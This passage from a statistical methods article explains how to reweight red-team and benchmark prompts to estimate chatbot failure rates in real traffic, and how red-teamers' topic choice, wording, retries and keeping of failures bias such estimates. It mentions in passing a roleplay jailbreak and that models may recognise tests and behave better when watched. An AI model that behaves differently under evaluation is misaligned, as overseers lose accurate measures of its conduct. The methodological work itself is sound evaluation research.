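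Kernel weighting then matches old men with young men. The men in the survey represent 2 million people, and this total is divided equally among the 500 men in the cohort, so each gets a weight of 4,000. Each of the 1,000 women gets 2,000. These weights remove the excess of women but leave the excess of old people unchanged, giving a weighted disease rate of 9.4%. Strong exchangeability fails because the disease rate among men is 8.4% in both the cohort and the raw survey, but 6% in the population.

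Using the survey weights in step 1 would help, but a bigger cohort or a more flexible regression would not. With the weights, the odds for the four groups, in the order of the table, are 1, 4, 2 and 8 per 10,000. No two groups then share a score, and the estimate is 7%.

### The size of the bias

Wang and colleagues corrected the kernel method by putting the survey weights back into the regression. To see how much the weights matter, Li simulated a population of a million people, about 30% of whom had the outcome. Two variables affected the outcome, and the reference survey oversampled people who scored high on one of them. Li drew three kinds of nonprobability sample, each of 2,500 people. One matched the population on both variables, another matched it on only one, and the third, made up of volunteers, matched it on neither. The table gives the average bias over 1,000 runs, as a percentage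 of the true mean.

| Estimate | Right mix of both | Right mix of one | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | −1.33% | 24.33% | 33.67% |
| Adjusted, survey weights ignored | 19.33% | 19.33% | 19.33% |
| Adjusted, survey weights used | −1.33% | −1.33% | −1.33% |

Ignoring the survey weights removed less than half of the bias for the volunteers and introduced a bias of 19% for the sample that was already representative. The −1.33% is probably a rounding effect, because it appears even for the raw average of the representative sample, and comparing an estimate of 0.296 with a true mean rounded to 0.3 gives the same figure.

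The 19.33% figures are identical because Li used inverse weighting here, not kernel matching. Weighting by the unweighted odds gives any cohort the composition of the raw survey, so the estimate takes on the raw survey's bias whatever the cohort looked like. In this respect, an unweighted fit is worse for inverse weighting than for kernel weighting, because the calculation then never uses the survey weights.

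Li also proposed an "adaptive" score as a compromise. The analyst fits the unweighted regression, fits a second regression to estimate how the survey's designers favoured some people over others, and adds the two results on the log-odds scale. In the simulations, this was as unbiased as the ordinary weighted fit, with little gain in precision. For the representative sample, it reduced the variance by 1% when the survey weights were fairly even and by 12% when they were very uneven. For the volunteers, the case most like an evaluation set, the two methods' variances differed by less than 3% in either direction.

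Li also used real data from a 2020 US National Institutes of Health study of how many American adults had COVID-19 antibodies but had never been diagnosed. More than 460,000 people volunteered. The researchers chose participants to match the adult population on six characteristics, including age, race and region, and 8,058 gave blood. The participants were not matched on other characteristics, and about 84% had a college degree, against 29% of adults. Li used sixteen variables to weight them towards a government telephone survey of 367,165 people. Before weighting, 3.77% of participants had antibodies. Weighting them without the survey's own weights raised the estimate only to 3.94%, while including those weights gave 4.65%, and the adaptive score gave 4.67%.

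These figures are consistent with the simulations but do not confirm them, because nobody knows the true rate. The gap between 3.94% and 4.65% is also smaller than the standard error of the 4.65% figure, which is 0.78 percentage points. Even so, researchers working on this study's later waves have adopted the correction. *Nonprobability follow-up sample analysis* (2023) uses kernel weights with a score fitted to the weighted survey.

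### Objections to the framework

The journal published two critical discussions alongside Li's paper. In one, *Comments on “Exchangeability assumption in propensity-score based adjustment methods”*, Saegusa (2024) objects that Li assumes the conclusion. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that people with equal scores are comparable by starting from an assumption about the features, which researchers can at least debate, whereas Li assumes comparability from the start. Saegusa thinks it would be plainer to assume ignorable selection, called "missing at random" in missing-data problems, and derive the rest.

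In *Author's response to comments* (2024), Li agrees that exchangeability is "presumed rather than guaranteed", as it is in any observational study, but doesn't supply the derivation. In *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) later adopted roughly the order Saegusa wanted, assuming ignorable selection and deriving exchangeability from it. This order is also more useful to evaluators, because it is much easier to ask whether testers picked prompts because a model had failed on them than to judge average failure rates at a score of 0.3.

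Saegusa's other worry is that taking part may itself change people. Hospital patients differ from everyone else partly because the hospital has treated them, and no score based on earlier characteristics can adjust for that. Li replies that there is only one outcome to estimate and no treatment to compare. This dismisses the worry too quickly, since the outcome may still depend on participation. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be an example.

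Saegusa also objects to the pooled regression itself. It models the probability that an entry in an artificial pool, where the same person can appear twice, is the cohort copy. People may have some idea of who joins a study, but they have hardly any idea of this probability, so an analyst is more likely to choose the wrong model. Li's response does not address this. The objection is weaker for prompts that red-teamers wrote, because these have no participation rate to model directly.

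Kim and Kwon (2024), in a discussion with the same title as Saegusa's, defend the unweighted regression as a first stage. They imagine the two samples as a single group drawn from the population, from which a second draw picks the cohort. If $p$ is the chance that a member of the combined group belongs to the cohort, counting anyone in both samples once, and $d$ is the survey weight, then

$$\frac{1}{\pi} = 1 + d\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

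On this view, an unweighted fit for $p$ is "fully justified" as long as the analyst then uses $d$ in the conversion. They and Li therefore agree that the mistake is treating the unweighted score as if it already described the population.

Kim and Kwon disagree with Li about cohorts that make up a large part of the population. They hold that Li's estimators assume hardly anyone is in both samples, and their own method did better in a simulation where the cohort was half the population. Li reran the comparison and found all the methods approximately unbiased when the regression was correct, even with a cohort that large. When the regression was wrong, inverse weighting with rescaled survey weights had the smallest bias in five of the six settings. With the most uneven sampling and the larger cohort, its bias was 0.05 percentage points, compared with 3 percentage points for Kim and Kwon's method.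 Their method also requires the analyst to identify everyone who is in both samples, which was not possible in the antibody study. Little of this matters for a popular chatbot, because its evaluation set is a tiny fraction of its traffic.

Advice on using survey weights still differs in the neighbouring field of estimating treatment effects from survey data. *Where to weight?* (2026) reviews recommendations that include leaving the weights out of the propensity model, adding them to it as a predictor, and using them in both the propensity model and the final analysis.

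### Uniform samples of traffic

A company that samples its own traffic can avoid the problem by choosing messages uniformly. Suppose every message has the same chance $q$ of entering the reference sample, so that every survey weight is $1/q$. With the survey weights, the odds that a pooled prompt came from the evaluation set are, as before,

$$\frac{p_w(x)}{1-p_w(x)} = \frac{n f_E(x)}{N f_T(x)}.$$

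Without them, the reference sample supplies only $qN f_T(x)$ prompts of this kind, so the odds are

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{1-p_0(x)} = \frac{n f_E(x)}{qN f_T(x)} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{p_w(x)}{1-p_w(x)}.$$

On the log-odds scale the two scores differ by the constant $\log(1/q)$. This is why Wang and colleagues can rescale the survey weights without harm. On the probability scale,

$$p_0 = \frac{p_w}{p_w + q(1-p_w)},$$

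which rises whenever $p_w$ rises. Each score is therefore a monotone function of the other, and two prompts that tie on one also tie on the other.

Strong exchangeability then adds nothing to weak exchangeability. Both scores sort prompts into the same groups, so the analyst can use either to compare the evaluation set with traffic. Within each group, the unweighted reference sample is a random draw from traffic, so the two have the same expected failure rate. In the chatbot example from the previous section, where the reference sample included one message in 100, removing the weights multiplies the odds for all four kinds of prompt by 100. For sensitive adversarial prompts, the odds rise from 0.064 to 6.4.

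In practice, the change of scale still affects the original version of kernel weighting, which measures gaps between probabilities. The change stretches some gaps more than others, so a fixed bandwidth would distribute the weights differently. The version in Li's 2024 paper avoids this by measuring the gaps in log-odds.

### Samples that favour flagged conversations

Companies have good reason not to sample uniformly, because failures are rare, graders are expensive, and failures are far more common among messages that an automatic filter has flagged. Suppose the filter flags 100,000 of 10 million messages. The model fails on 5% of flagged messages and 0.02% of the others, so the true failure rate is about 70 per 100,000. Staff draw a reference sample of 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged messages and record the sampling rates.

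The analyst runs the same filter on the 1,000 prompts in the evaluation set, and it flags 500. Half of the raw reference sample is also flagged, so an unweighted regression finds no difference between the two and gives every prompt a score of 1/11. Kernel weighting then gives each prompt the same weight, 10,000 messages, and the estimate is 2,510 failures per 100,000, about 36 times the true rate. With the survey weights in the regression, each flagged prompt represents 200 messages and each unflagged one 19,800, and the expected estimate equals the true rate.

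This coincidence is more likely with prompts than with people. Red-teamers and the staff who design traffic samples both look for problems, so their collections will tend to over-represent the same kinds of prompts. The more closely their over-representation matches, the more representative the evaluation set will appear in an unweighted comparison.

Sampling can also be unintentionally uneven. If staff pick conversations at random and keep one random message from each, a message in a 40-message conversation is one-fortieth as likely to be sampled as a message that stands alone, so the sample contains too few messages from long conversations. Many evaluation prompts are single messages, so an unweighted comparison would understate how badly the evaluation set covers long conversations.

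Inverse propensity weighting doesn't need the strong assumption if the analyst fits it with the survey weights, as in the six steps, or corrects an unweighted classifier with Elliott and Valliant's multiplication. Li's adaptive score is the same correction with an estimated sampling chance. Liu and colleagues kept the second regression but replaced the first with gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. They found that this did better, especially when the relation between features and participation was far from a straight line. They used the flexible method in the first stage because nobody knows how volunteers select themselves, whereas a survey's documentation usually explains how its designers chose people. A company that wrote its own sampling rule can often calculate the sampling chance exactly, even for an invented prompt, by running the filter on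 it.

Weak exchangeability also depends on how the prompts got into the evaluation set, so no design for the traffic sample can guarantee it. Li warns that if an important feature is missing from either the traffic sample or the evaluation set, the estimate will be biased whichever balancing score the analyst chooses.

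## Which assumption breaks when red-teamers choose the prompts?

When red-teamers choose the prompts, the assumption of ignorable selection fails, because among prompts with the same recorded features, those on which the model fails become more likely to enter the evaluation set than those it handles well. Weak exchangeability then fails too, and so does strong exchangeability, since it implies the weak form.

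Reweighting fails when red-teamers choose prompts using a cue to failure that the recorded features leave out. Their knowledge of what the test is for does no harm in itself. In the chatbot example, they knew the purpose and acted on it, so an adversarially phrased message on a sensitive topic was more than 6,000 times as likely to be in the evaluation set as a plainly phrased message on an ordinary topic. Weighting still recovered the true rate on average because the red-teamers chose by topic and phrasing, and the analyst had a record of both.

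### A cue that nobody recorded

Suppose nobody had labelled the prompts by phrasing, so the analyst could weight them only by topic. The evaluation set contains 800 sensitive prompts, and the model fails on 128.8 of them on average, or 16.1%. Users sent 200,000 sensitive messages, so she estimates that 32,200 of them led to failures. The 200 ordinary prompts produce 2.01 failures on average, about 1%, which she scales up to 98,490 failures in 9.8 million ordinary messages. Her overall estimate is about 1,307 failures per 100,000 messages, roughly 32 times the true rate of 41.

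Weighting by topic helped, since the raw failure rate was 13,081 per 100,000. But half the ordinary prompts in the test had adversarial phrasing, compared with one in a thousand ordinary messages in traffic, and the analyst can't see this. Three-quarters of the failures in her estimate come from ordinary messages.

The size of the error within each kind of prompt follows from a short formula. Let $c$ be the unrecorded cue, $\pi(x,c)$ the participation rate of messages with features $x$ and cue $c$, and $m(x,c)$ their failure rate. Then

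$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \text{evaluation set}] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \text{traffic}] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\{\pi(x,c),\, m(x,c) \mid x\}}{\mathbb{E}\{\pi(x,c) \mid x\}},$$

where the covariance and the average run over all traffic messages with features $x$. (For invented prompts, $\pi$ stands for how common a wording is in the test relative to traffic.) For sensitive messages the covariance is 0.000585 and the average participation rate is 0.004. The ratio is 14.6 percentage points, exactly the gap between the 16.1% failure rate in the test and the 1.5% in traffic.

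The covariance is zero if red-teamers ignore the cue or if the cue does not predict failure. A red-teamer who sets every story in Norway distorts the sample, but this biases the estimate only if the model handles Norwegian stories unusually badly or well. When the unrecorded cue is phrasing, red-teamers do select on it and it does predict failure. A sensitive message on which the model fails is about 13 times as likely to be in the test as one on which it succeeds, and for ordinary messages the factor is about 85.

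### Why survey weights cannot repair it

In the previous section's health example, putting the survey weights back into the regression removed all the bias. The same step does not help here, because a different equality has failed. The table compares disease rates among people, and failure rates among prompts, that the analyst treats as alike.

| Group | Evaluation set or cohort | Unweighted reference sample | Traffic or population |
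|---|---|---|---|
| Men, when the regression ignores survey weights | 8.4% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Sensitive prompts, when nobody records phrasing | 16.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The first row shows the failure Wang and colleagues identified, in which only the link to the population fails. The survey weights can restore that link because the survey's designers know how heavily they sampled each group.

In the second row, the evaluation set differs from both the reference sample and traffic. The reference sample already matches traffic because it is a uniform draw. If the company had oversampled flagged conversations, survey weights would have made the reference sample match traffic, but those weights contain no information about why a red-teamer chose one sensitive prompt over another.

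Weak exchangeability concerns only averages, so errors in opposite directions could cancel among prompts with the same score. But when red-teamers choose the prompts, the errors are mostly in one direction. If the model fails more often in the test than in traffic on every kind of prompt, averaging over the kinds can't make the two failure rates equal.

The analyst also cannot discover the problem from her own data. She has grades for 800 sensitive prompts but none for traffic, so her data are compatible with any failure rate in traffic. Kawano and colleagues point out that labelled data alone cannot validate assumptions about how the labelled units were selected. They add that prediction-powered inference, which uses an automatic grader on everything and corrects its errors using a graded subset, inherits the same bias if the graded subset is a selected one.

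Red-teamers can influence what enters an evaluation set in at least four ways: they choose topics, choose words, retry until something fails, and decide afterwards what to keep. These practices can violate different assumptions behind reweighting, and some do much more damage than others.

### Choosing the topic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how an early red-team dataset was collected. Zollo and colleagues later used this Anthropic dataset. The models are long obsolete, but the paper is still useful for showing how such a dataset is made. The organisers recruited 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to "make the AI behave badly". Workers saw a short list of example topics but otherwise chose their own, within their personal tolerance for upsetting material.

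Reviewers later read 1,000 of the attacks and gave each up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying. Few people use a chatbot mainly for these things, but an analyst can correct for an excess of hate speech by giving those prompts less weight, if she can identify them. The reviewers often used the tag "Other". They also tagged only about 3% of the collection, so she would have to label the rest, as well as real traffic, under the same scheme.

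Topics missing from the red-team prompts are a harder problem. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though the models' training data included Python code. The overlap assumption therefore fails for coding requests, and reweighting hate-speech prompts can't show how a model would respond to a coding request. The analyst must either collect coding prompts or limit her estimate to traffic without code.

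One remedy is to start from a list of harms and ask red-teamers to cover it. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining this with free exploration, since people find attacks that no list anticipates. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-team datasets and found that professional background affects whether someone treats the work as exploration or as classification. Classification suits weighting better because the categories exist before the prompts do, but it leaves out any harms the list's author didn't think of.

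PRISM, whose participants were not red-teamers, shows how far instructions alone can shift conversation topics. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold two conversations of each of three types. In "unguided" conversations, participants could talk to the model about anything. In "values guided" ones, they were to raise something that was important to them or represented their values. In "controversy guided" ones, they were to raise something people in their community, culture or country would disagree on.

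The controversy instruction produced more conversations about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and the values instruction produced more about relationships, religion and job hunting. Unguided participants talked more about recipes, travel and popular culture. Of 22 topics, only climate change had no significant association with the type of conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), which kept only English conversations without flagged personal information, counts 2,876 unguided, 2,308 values-guided and 2,279 controversy-guided conversations, so about 61% were guided.

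This distortion is largely correctable because PRISM records the type of every conversation. The analyst cannot weight by type directly, since messages in ordinary traffic aren't labeled "controversy guided", but she can label topics in both collections and weight by those. She should do so even if she only wants to compare models, because rankings can change with conversation type. Kirk and colleagues found that zephyr-7b ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

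### Choosing the words

The assumption of ignorable selection is most likely to fail after the topic is fixed, when the red-teamer writes the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues asked their workers to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to describe their plan before each attack. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. The prompts tagged "violence" in this collection therefore mostly reflect the habits of a few dozen practised people.

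Knowing which red-teamer wrote a prompt helps predict whether it works, but the analyst can't use the writer as a feature because the red-teamers don't appear in real traffic. She would need to describe what skilled red-teamers do differently, in terms that a labeller could also apply to ordinary users' messages.

When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, their main results did not change. Those results compared models, and the organisers had assigned workers to models at random. The adjustment supports the claim that one model was harder for these workers to attack than another, but it does not show how often either model would fail for the public.

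Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, contains 544 prompts in families of four. The prompts in each family test the same skill by the same logic and differ only in surface details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Among the 12 best models, failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed on the same prompt. Models failed on that prompt in 78 of 108 runs, and on the other three combined in 11 of 324.

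No ordinary list of features would distinguish those four prompts. An analyst who sampled evenly from the family would find a failure rate of 21%. A tester who picked prompts in proportion to how often they fail would find a rate of about 64% (assuming the 11 failures were spread evenly), even though the recorded features of the two samples would be identical. Kelly and colleagues chose this family as a striking example, but the pattern was common. In 83 of the 122 families on which at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failures.

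PRISM's participants also chose their own words, but this is less likely to bias the reweighting. They were there to express opinions rather than to break the models, and they wrote their opening messages before seeing any reply. An instruction to be controversial might still have made a question about abortion sharper. PRISM allows a partial check, because the same topics occur under different instructions. If the instructions changed only the mix of topics, a given model's ratings on a given topic should not depend on the type of conversation. Later messages are riskier to reweight, because participants wrote them in response to what a model had said.

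Measuring how much the prompts differ from traffic does not show whether a weighted estimate is biased. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Such a difference biases a weighted estimate only if it predicts failure and the features omit it. Kaur also notes that a comparison with ordinary traffic does not show how far the benchmarks are from adversarial traffic, where most of the danger may lie. Kaur requires a "linking assumption" between test and deployment. For a weighted estimate, that assumption is ignorable selection or its equivalent for invented prompts.

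### Retrying until the model fails

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If a prompt fails on a share $p$ of runs, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^k$. A red-teamer who reruns a prompt until it fails, then records the failure, will get a much higher failure rate than someone who runs the prompt once.

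| Chance of failure on one run | Chance of a recorded failure within ten tries | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2 times |
| 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.6 times |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 times |

If a prompt fails 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance of recording at least one failure in ten tries, but a fresh run still fails only 10% of the time. The overstatement is greatest for rare failures, which make up most of what an analyst wants to estimate in traffic. Weighting cannot remove it, because each grade records whether the model ever failed in ten tries, while a user who sends the message once gets one reply.

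In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates based on one attempt per prompt and on the best of many attempts estimate different quantities, so they aren't comparable. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, they varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

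That variety matters when people retry. If one prompt always works and another never does, the average chance of success is 50% however many times the red-teamer tries each one. If both work half the time, the average is still 50% for a single try, but it rises to nearly 100% over ten tries.

Some collections include a mild form of retrying. In the Anthropic study, workers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one, so they had two chances to get a harmful reply. A model that fails on 10% of single replies will produce at least one failure in 19% of such pairs. If the chosen reply stays in the conversation, the next message also follows a more harmful history than it would if the reply had been picked at random.

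Rewording a prompt between attempts may also make it much more dangerous than the original, because each round searches for wording that makes the model fail. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes an automated system that does this, and all 45 of its starting prompts led to confirmed failures. The first attempt made the model fail for about 90% of the reasoning and tool-use prompts, but for only 40% of the instruction-following prompts, which needed 2.4 rounds on average. Running the final prompts again will not undo the effect of this search.

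The analyst therefore has to know whether the grades come from the red-teamers' original search or from a new run. Recorded outcomes include every success the red-teamers got by luck. Running the prompts again removes that luck but keeps whatever wording the search turned up. Fresh runs of a fixed set can be quite stable. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 tests of AI agents three times, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by no more than one.

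*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for jailbreaks, which counts a prompt as a success only if the judge labels all $k$ evaluations harmful. This rule excludes prompts that succeed by chance, so it suits someone looking for reliable attacks, but it underestimates the rate of harmful replies. A prompt that gets a harmful reply on 10% of runs would almost never qualify, even though one in ten users who sent it would get a harmful reply. The reweighted estimate should instead use each prompt's average rate of harmful replies over fresh runs.

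### Keeping the failures

In the last route, selection happens after the prompts are written. Staff run a batch of prompts through a model, discard those it handled well and keep the rest for testing later models. Whether a prompt enters the evaluation set then depends directly on the outcome, no matter who wrote it. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts were selected this way from ordinary users' messages, as Williams and colleagues describe.

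Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 prompts with identical recorded features. It fails half the time on 100 of them and 1% of the time on the other 900, so its average failure rate is 5.9%. Staff run each prompt once and keep only the failures, on average 50 from the first group and 9 from the second, so the kept set has a recorded failure rate of 100%. When staff run those 59 prompts again on the same model, about 42.5% fail. The rate drops because some prompts failed the first time by chance, but it is still about seven times the average for all 1,000 prompts.

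In general, keeping prompts that failed once and then running them afresh gives an expected rate of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2 \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[p \mid x]} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid x] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p \mid x)}{\mathbb{E}[p \mid x]},$$

where $p$ is a prompt's chance of failure on one run. This is the earlier covariance formula with the participation rate proportional to $p$. If all prompts with the same features were equally fragile, the variance would be zero and fresh runs would repair everything. The remaining bias depends on how much fragility varies among prompts that look the same in the records, and the families in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that it can vary a lot.

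Trying each prompt more times makes the kept set less biased. If staff try each prompt up to ten times, they keep about 186, including 86 of the sturdier ones. Those 186 prompts fail only 27% of the time in a fresh run, but their recorded failure rate is still 100%.

Kelly and colleagues openly built this kind of filter into their benchmark. They wrote new questions and ran each one four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 runs went wrong. For the variants, they added two newer models and applied the same rule. Later they removed questions that people found hard or ambiguous, which partly offsets the first filter. They also cut each family from five prompts to four. If no variant had a known flaw, they dropped a redundant one that models passed most often.

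Every prompt in the set had therefore made at least one model fail. Yet in fresh single runs, the best five of the 18 models tested gave wrong or missing answers only 2% to 4% of the time. Part of the drop reflects progress, since 16 of the 18 models came out after collection ended, and part reflects chance in the filtering. If every model on the panel failed on a prompt in only 1% of runs, that prompt would still have an 18% chance of being included.

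Even 2% to 4% is not an estimate of how often these models fail on easy everyday questions, and Kelly and colleagues say their set is not a uniform sample of such questions. They take some comfort from the newer models performing similarly on the original questions and the variants. But they filtered both for failures, so the comparison cannot show how the filtering affected the results.

A better check is to keep some unfiltered prompts. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, contains 437 questions filtered using GPT-3 as the target and 380 unfiltered ones, and reports results for each part separately. An analyst with such a set can see how much the filter changed a new model's failure rate, although even the unfiltered questions were written for a test, not taken from real traffic.

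### The same prompt in real use

A perfectly random sample of traffic would satisfy ignorable selection, and an estimate from it could still be wrong. The weighting method also assumes outcome stability: the same prompt must produce the same distribution of outcomes in the test as in real use,

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{prompt}, \text{test}) = P(y=1 \mid \text{prompt}, \text{real use}).$$

This condition is about what happens after someone has chosen the prompt, so no choice of weights can guarantee it. It is the part of Saegusa's objection about hospital patients that applies most directly to AI.

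A model's settings can affect its measured failure rate as much as the choice of prompts does. Kelly and colleagues ran their benchmark without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and without tools such as code execution, which a commercial chatbot might use to count letters or check a sum. They also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon failed on 4.4% of single runs at high effort and 9.1% at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed on 8.3% at maximum effort and 20.7% at low effort. If most users get the low setting, a test at the highest one will understate their failure rate by half or more, even with the same prompts.

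Williams and colleagues separated this problem from changes in the prompts themselves. They took users' conversations with GPT-5.4, had the same model regenerate the last reply in their test environment, and compared the failure rates with those of the real replies. Since neither the model nor the mix of prompts had changed, they attributed the differences to the environment, such as tools that did not work as they do in the product. For the categories they forecast worst, this mismatch contributed more to the error than the change in users' prompts between releases. The study sampled prompts uniformly, so red-teamers' choices did not cause the mismatch.

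The outcome also depends on who grades it. The Anthropic workers rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement among the four raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 once the organisers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Reweighting the workers' own ratings to match traffic estimates how often those workers would have called a reply a success, which is different from what a company measures when it monitors its traffic with an automatic grader.

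Models can also recognise many tests and may behave better when they do, which would lower the estimated rate of bad behaviour, while selection bias raises it. Red-team prompts are presumably easier to recognise than ordinary messages, so this error could be largest in the prompt sets where selection bias is also greatest. An analyst who got a plausible estimate from such a set could not tell whether the two errors had cancelled out.

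### How careful red-teaming could satisfy the assumption

Red-team prompts can still be useful for estimation. An organiser could assign each prompt's topic and tactic at random, fix the number of prompts in advance, and keep every prompt, including those the model handles well. Writers could work without access to any model, so that they couldn't retry. One labeller could classify the tactics in both the test set and real traffic, and the developer could run the whole set on the new model. Under these rules, no observed outcome can affect which prompts enter the set. The only remaining threat to ignorable selection is the writer's judgement of what will work within the assigned topic and tactic.

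The chatbot example suggests that this can be a modest problem. Suppose professional red-teamers are twice as good as users at writing sensitive adversarial prompts, so that the chatbot fails on 40% of theirs instead of 20%. With topic and phrasing recorded, the extra skill adds 2,000 failures to the expected total of 4,125. The estimate rises from 41 to 61 per 100,000, which is 48% too high. That error would be large for a national survey, but it is small compared with the factor of 32 that came from leaving phrasing unrecorded. Recording topic and phrasing limits the error to the kinds of prompt that red-teamers distort, and adversarial messages are a tiny part of traffic.

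This defence has two problems. The first, a practical one, is that such rules would make red-teamers worse at finding attacks, which often takes trial and error. In the *AdversaBench* experiment, a single attempt would have missed 60% of the failures on prompts about following instructions. Recording tactics also works only for tactics that somebody has already named. Ganguli and colleagues found in their own informal tests that asking a model to play a malevolent character got past its training, but the attack does not appear in the dataset they released.

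The second difficulty is with ordinary, plain messages, which make up 98% of traffic. When an ordinary-looking question makes a model fail, there is no tactic to record. If testers fill the ordinary category with questions on which the model fails 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, the weighted estimate rises to about 1,010 per 100,000, even though every topic and phrasing label is correct. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that testers can find many such questions when they look. So red-teamers may be the wrong people to write the ordinary prompts, even if they are acceptable authors of the adversarial ones under strict rules.

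## Can a richer description of the prompts repair the weighting?

The chatbot estimate in the previous section came out 32 times too high because nobody had recorded the phrasing of the prompts. The obvious remedy is to record more, which is easier for prompts than for people. An epidemiologist can't record everything about a volunteer that affects the risk of heart disease, but a language model's reply depends only on its input, its settings and some random numbers. The input consists of the prompt, the earlier conversation, the system prompt and whatever the model's tools return, and a company can in principle log all of it.

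Let $z$ be this complete record, and suppose the developer runs every evaluation prompt afresh and grades the new reply. Then

$$P(y=1 \mid z, \text{chosen for the test}) = P(y=1 \mid z).$$

A red-teamer may have picked $z$ because it is devious, but the model receives only $z$, so the red-teamer's reasons can affect the reply only through $z$. Because the record contains every cue the model could react to, ignorable selection holds however the prompts got into the set.

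As before, the grades must come from fresh runs, not from the red-teamers' original attempts. The record must also be complete. Logging only the user's words leaves out the pages a model finds when it searches the web, and those pages will be different in March and in June.

### No text in common

When prompts are described by their exact text, hardly any full conversations appear in both the test and real traffic, apart from greetings and stock phrases. An analyst who weights each evaluation prompt in proportion to its frequency in traffic will therefore give nearly all of them a weight of zero. If the only shared texts are "hi" and "thanks", her weighted failure rate will cover only those two prompts.

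D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that overlap gets worse as researchers record more about each person, because the records come closer to predicting selection perfectly. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that in some special cases an extra variable doesn't even help with ignorability.

Reweighting requires every kind of prompt in real traffic to appear in the test as well, but not the reverse. Describing each prompt by its full text fails this requirement, because most of what users type never appears in any test.

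Some of this failure is only apparent. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated data in which a single hidden variable determined who received a treatment, and everyone had a reasonable chance of receiving it. They then encoded that variable in many sparse features, as text does. As they added features, the estimated probabilities of treatment moved towards 0 and 1 more often, making the weights extreme, although the true probabilities were unchanged. A red-team set might likewise contain plenty of prompts that could stand in for users' messages, but an analyst comparing full texts would find no matches.

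### When a classifier can tell the collections apart

Small differences add up quickly. Suppose a prompt is described by independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a number, and each feature is true of 50% of traffic messages and 60% of evaluation prompts. The table shows how often the best possible classifier can tell which collection a prompt came from, given an equal mix of the two. It also shows the effective sample size of 1,000 correctly weighted evaluation prompts.

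| Number of features | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 665 |
| 50 | 76% | 130 |
| 100 | 84% | 17 |
| 150 | 89% | 2 |

Each feature that a prompt lacks multiplies its weight by $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, and each one it has multiplies the weight by $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. The largest possible weight is about 9 times the average with 10 features and about five billion times the average with 100. These features may all be unrelated to failure, so the analyst can lose nearly all her precision without removing any bias. The effect is weaker with real features because they are correlated, and a feature that mostly repeats the others adds little to the classifier's accuracy.

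D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every unit's probability of belonging to each group is at least $\eta$, no classifier can identify the group correctly more than $1-\eta$ of the time. So if a classifier is 99% accurate, some of those probabilities must be 1% or less.

If a classifier correctly labels 99% of traffic messages and mislabels only 1% of evaluation prompts as traffic, that 1% of prompts must carry 99% of the weight, because correct weights make the evaluation set look like traffic. In a set of 1,000, ten prompts would carry 99% of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about ten. Accuracy of this order is plausible for evaluation prompts, since even a simple classifier in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rated only 14.8% of one set as resembling real use.

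Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. In the chatbot example with both topic and phrasing recorded, 100 ordinary plain prompts carried 98% of the weight. Cutting each of those prompts' weights from 97,902 to the next-highest value, 1,187.5, would raise the effective sample size from 104 to about 294. But it would also raise the expected estimate from 41 to about 961 failures per 100,000 messages, because the cap restores most of the original imbalance.

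### Descriptions between labels and full text

The analyst can describe each prompt in more detail than a few labels give, without using the whole text. A common choice is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

| Description | Do matching prompts fail equally often in the test and in traffic? | Do both collections contain matching prompts? |
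|---|---|---|
| A few labels, such as topic and phrasing | Only if testers' choices within a label are unrelated to failure | Usually |
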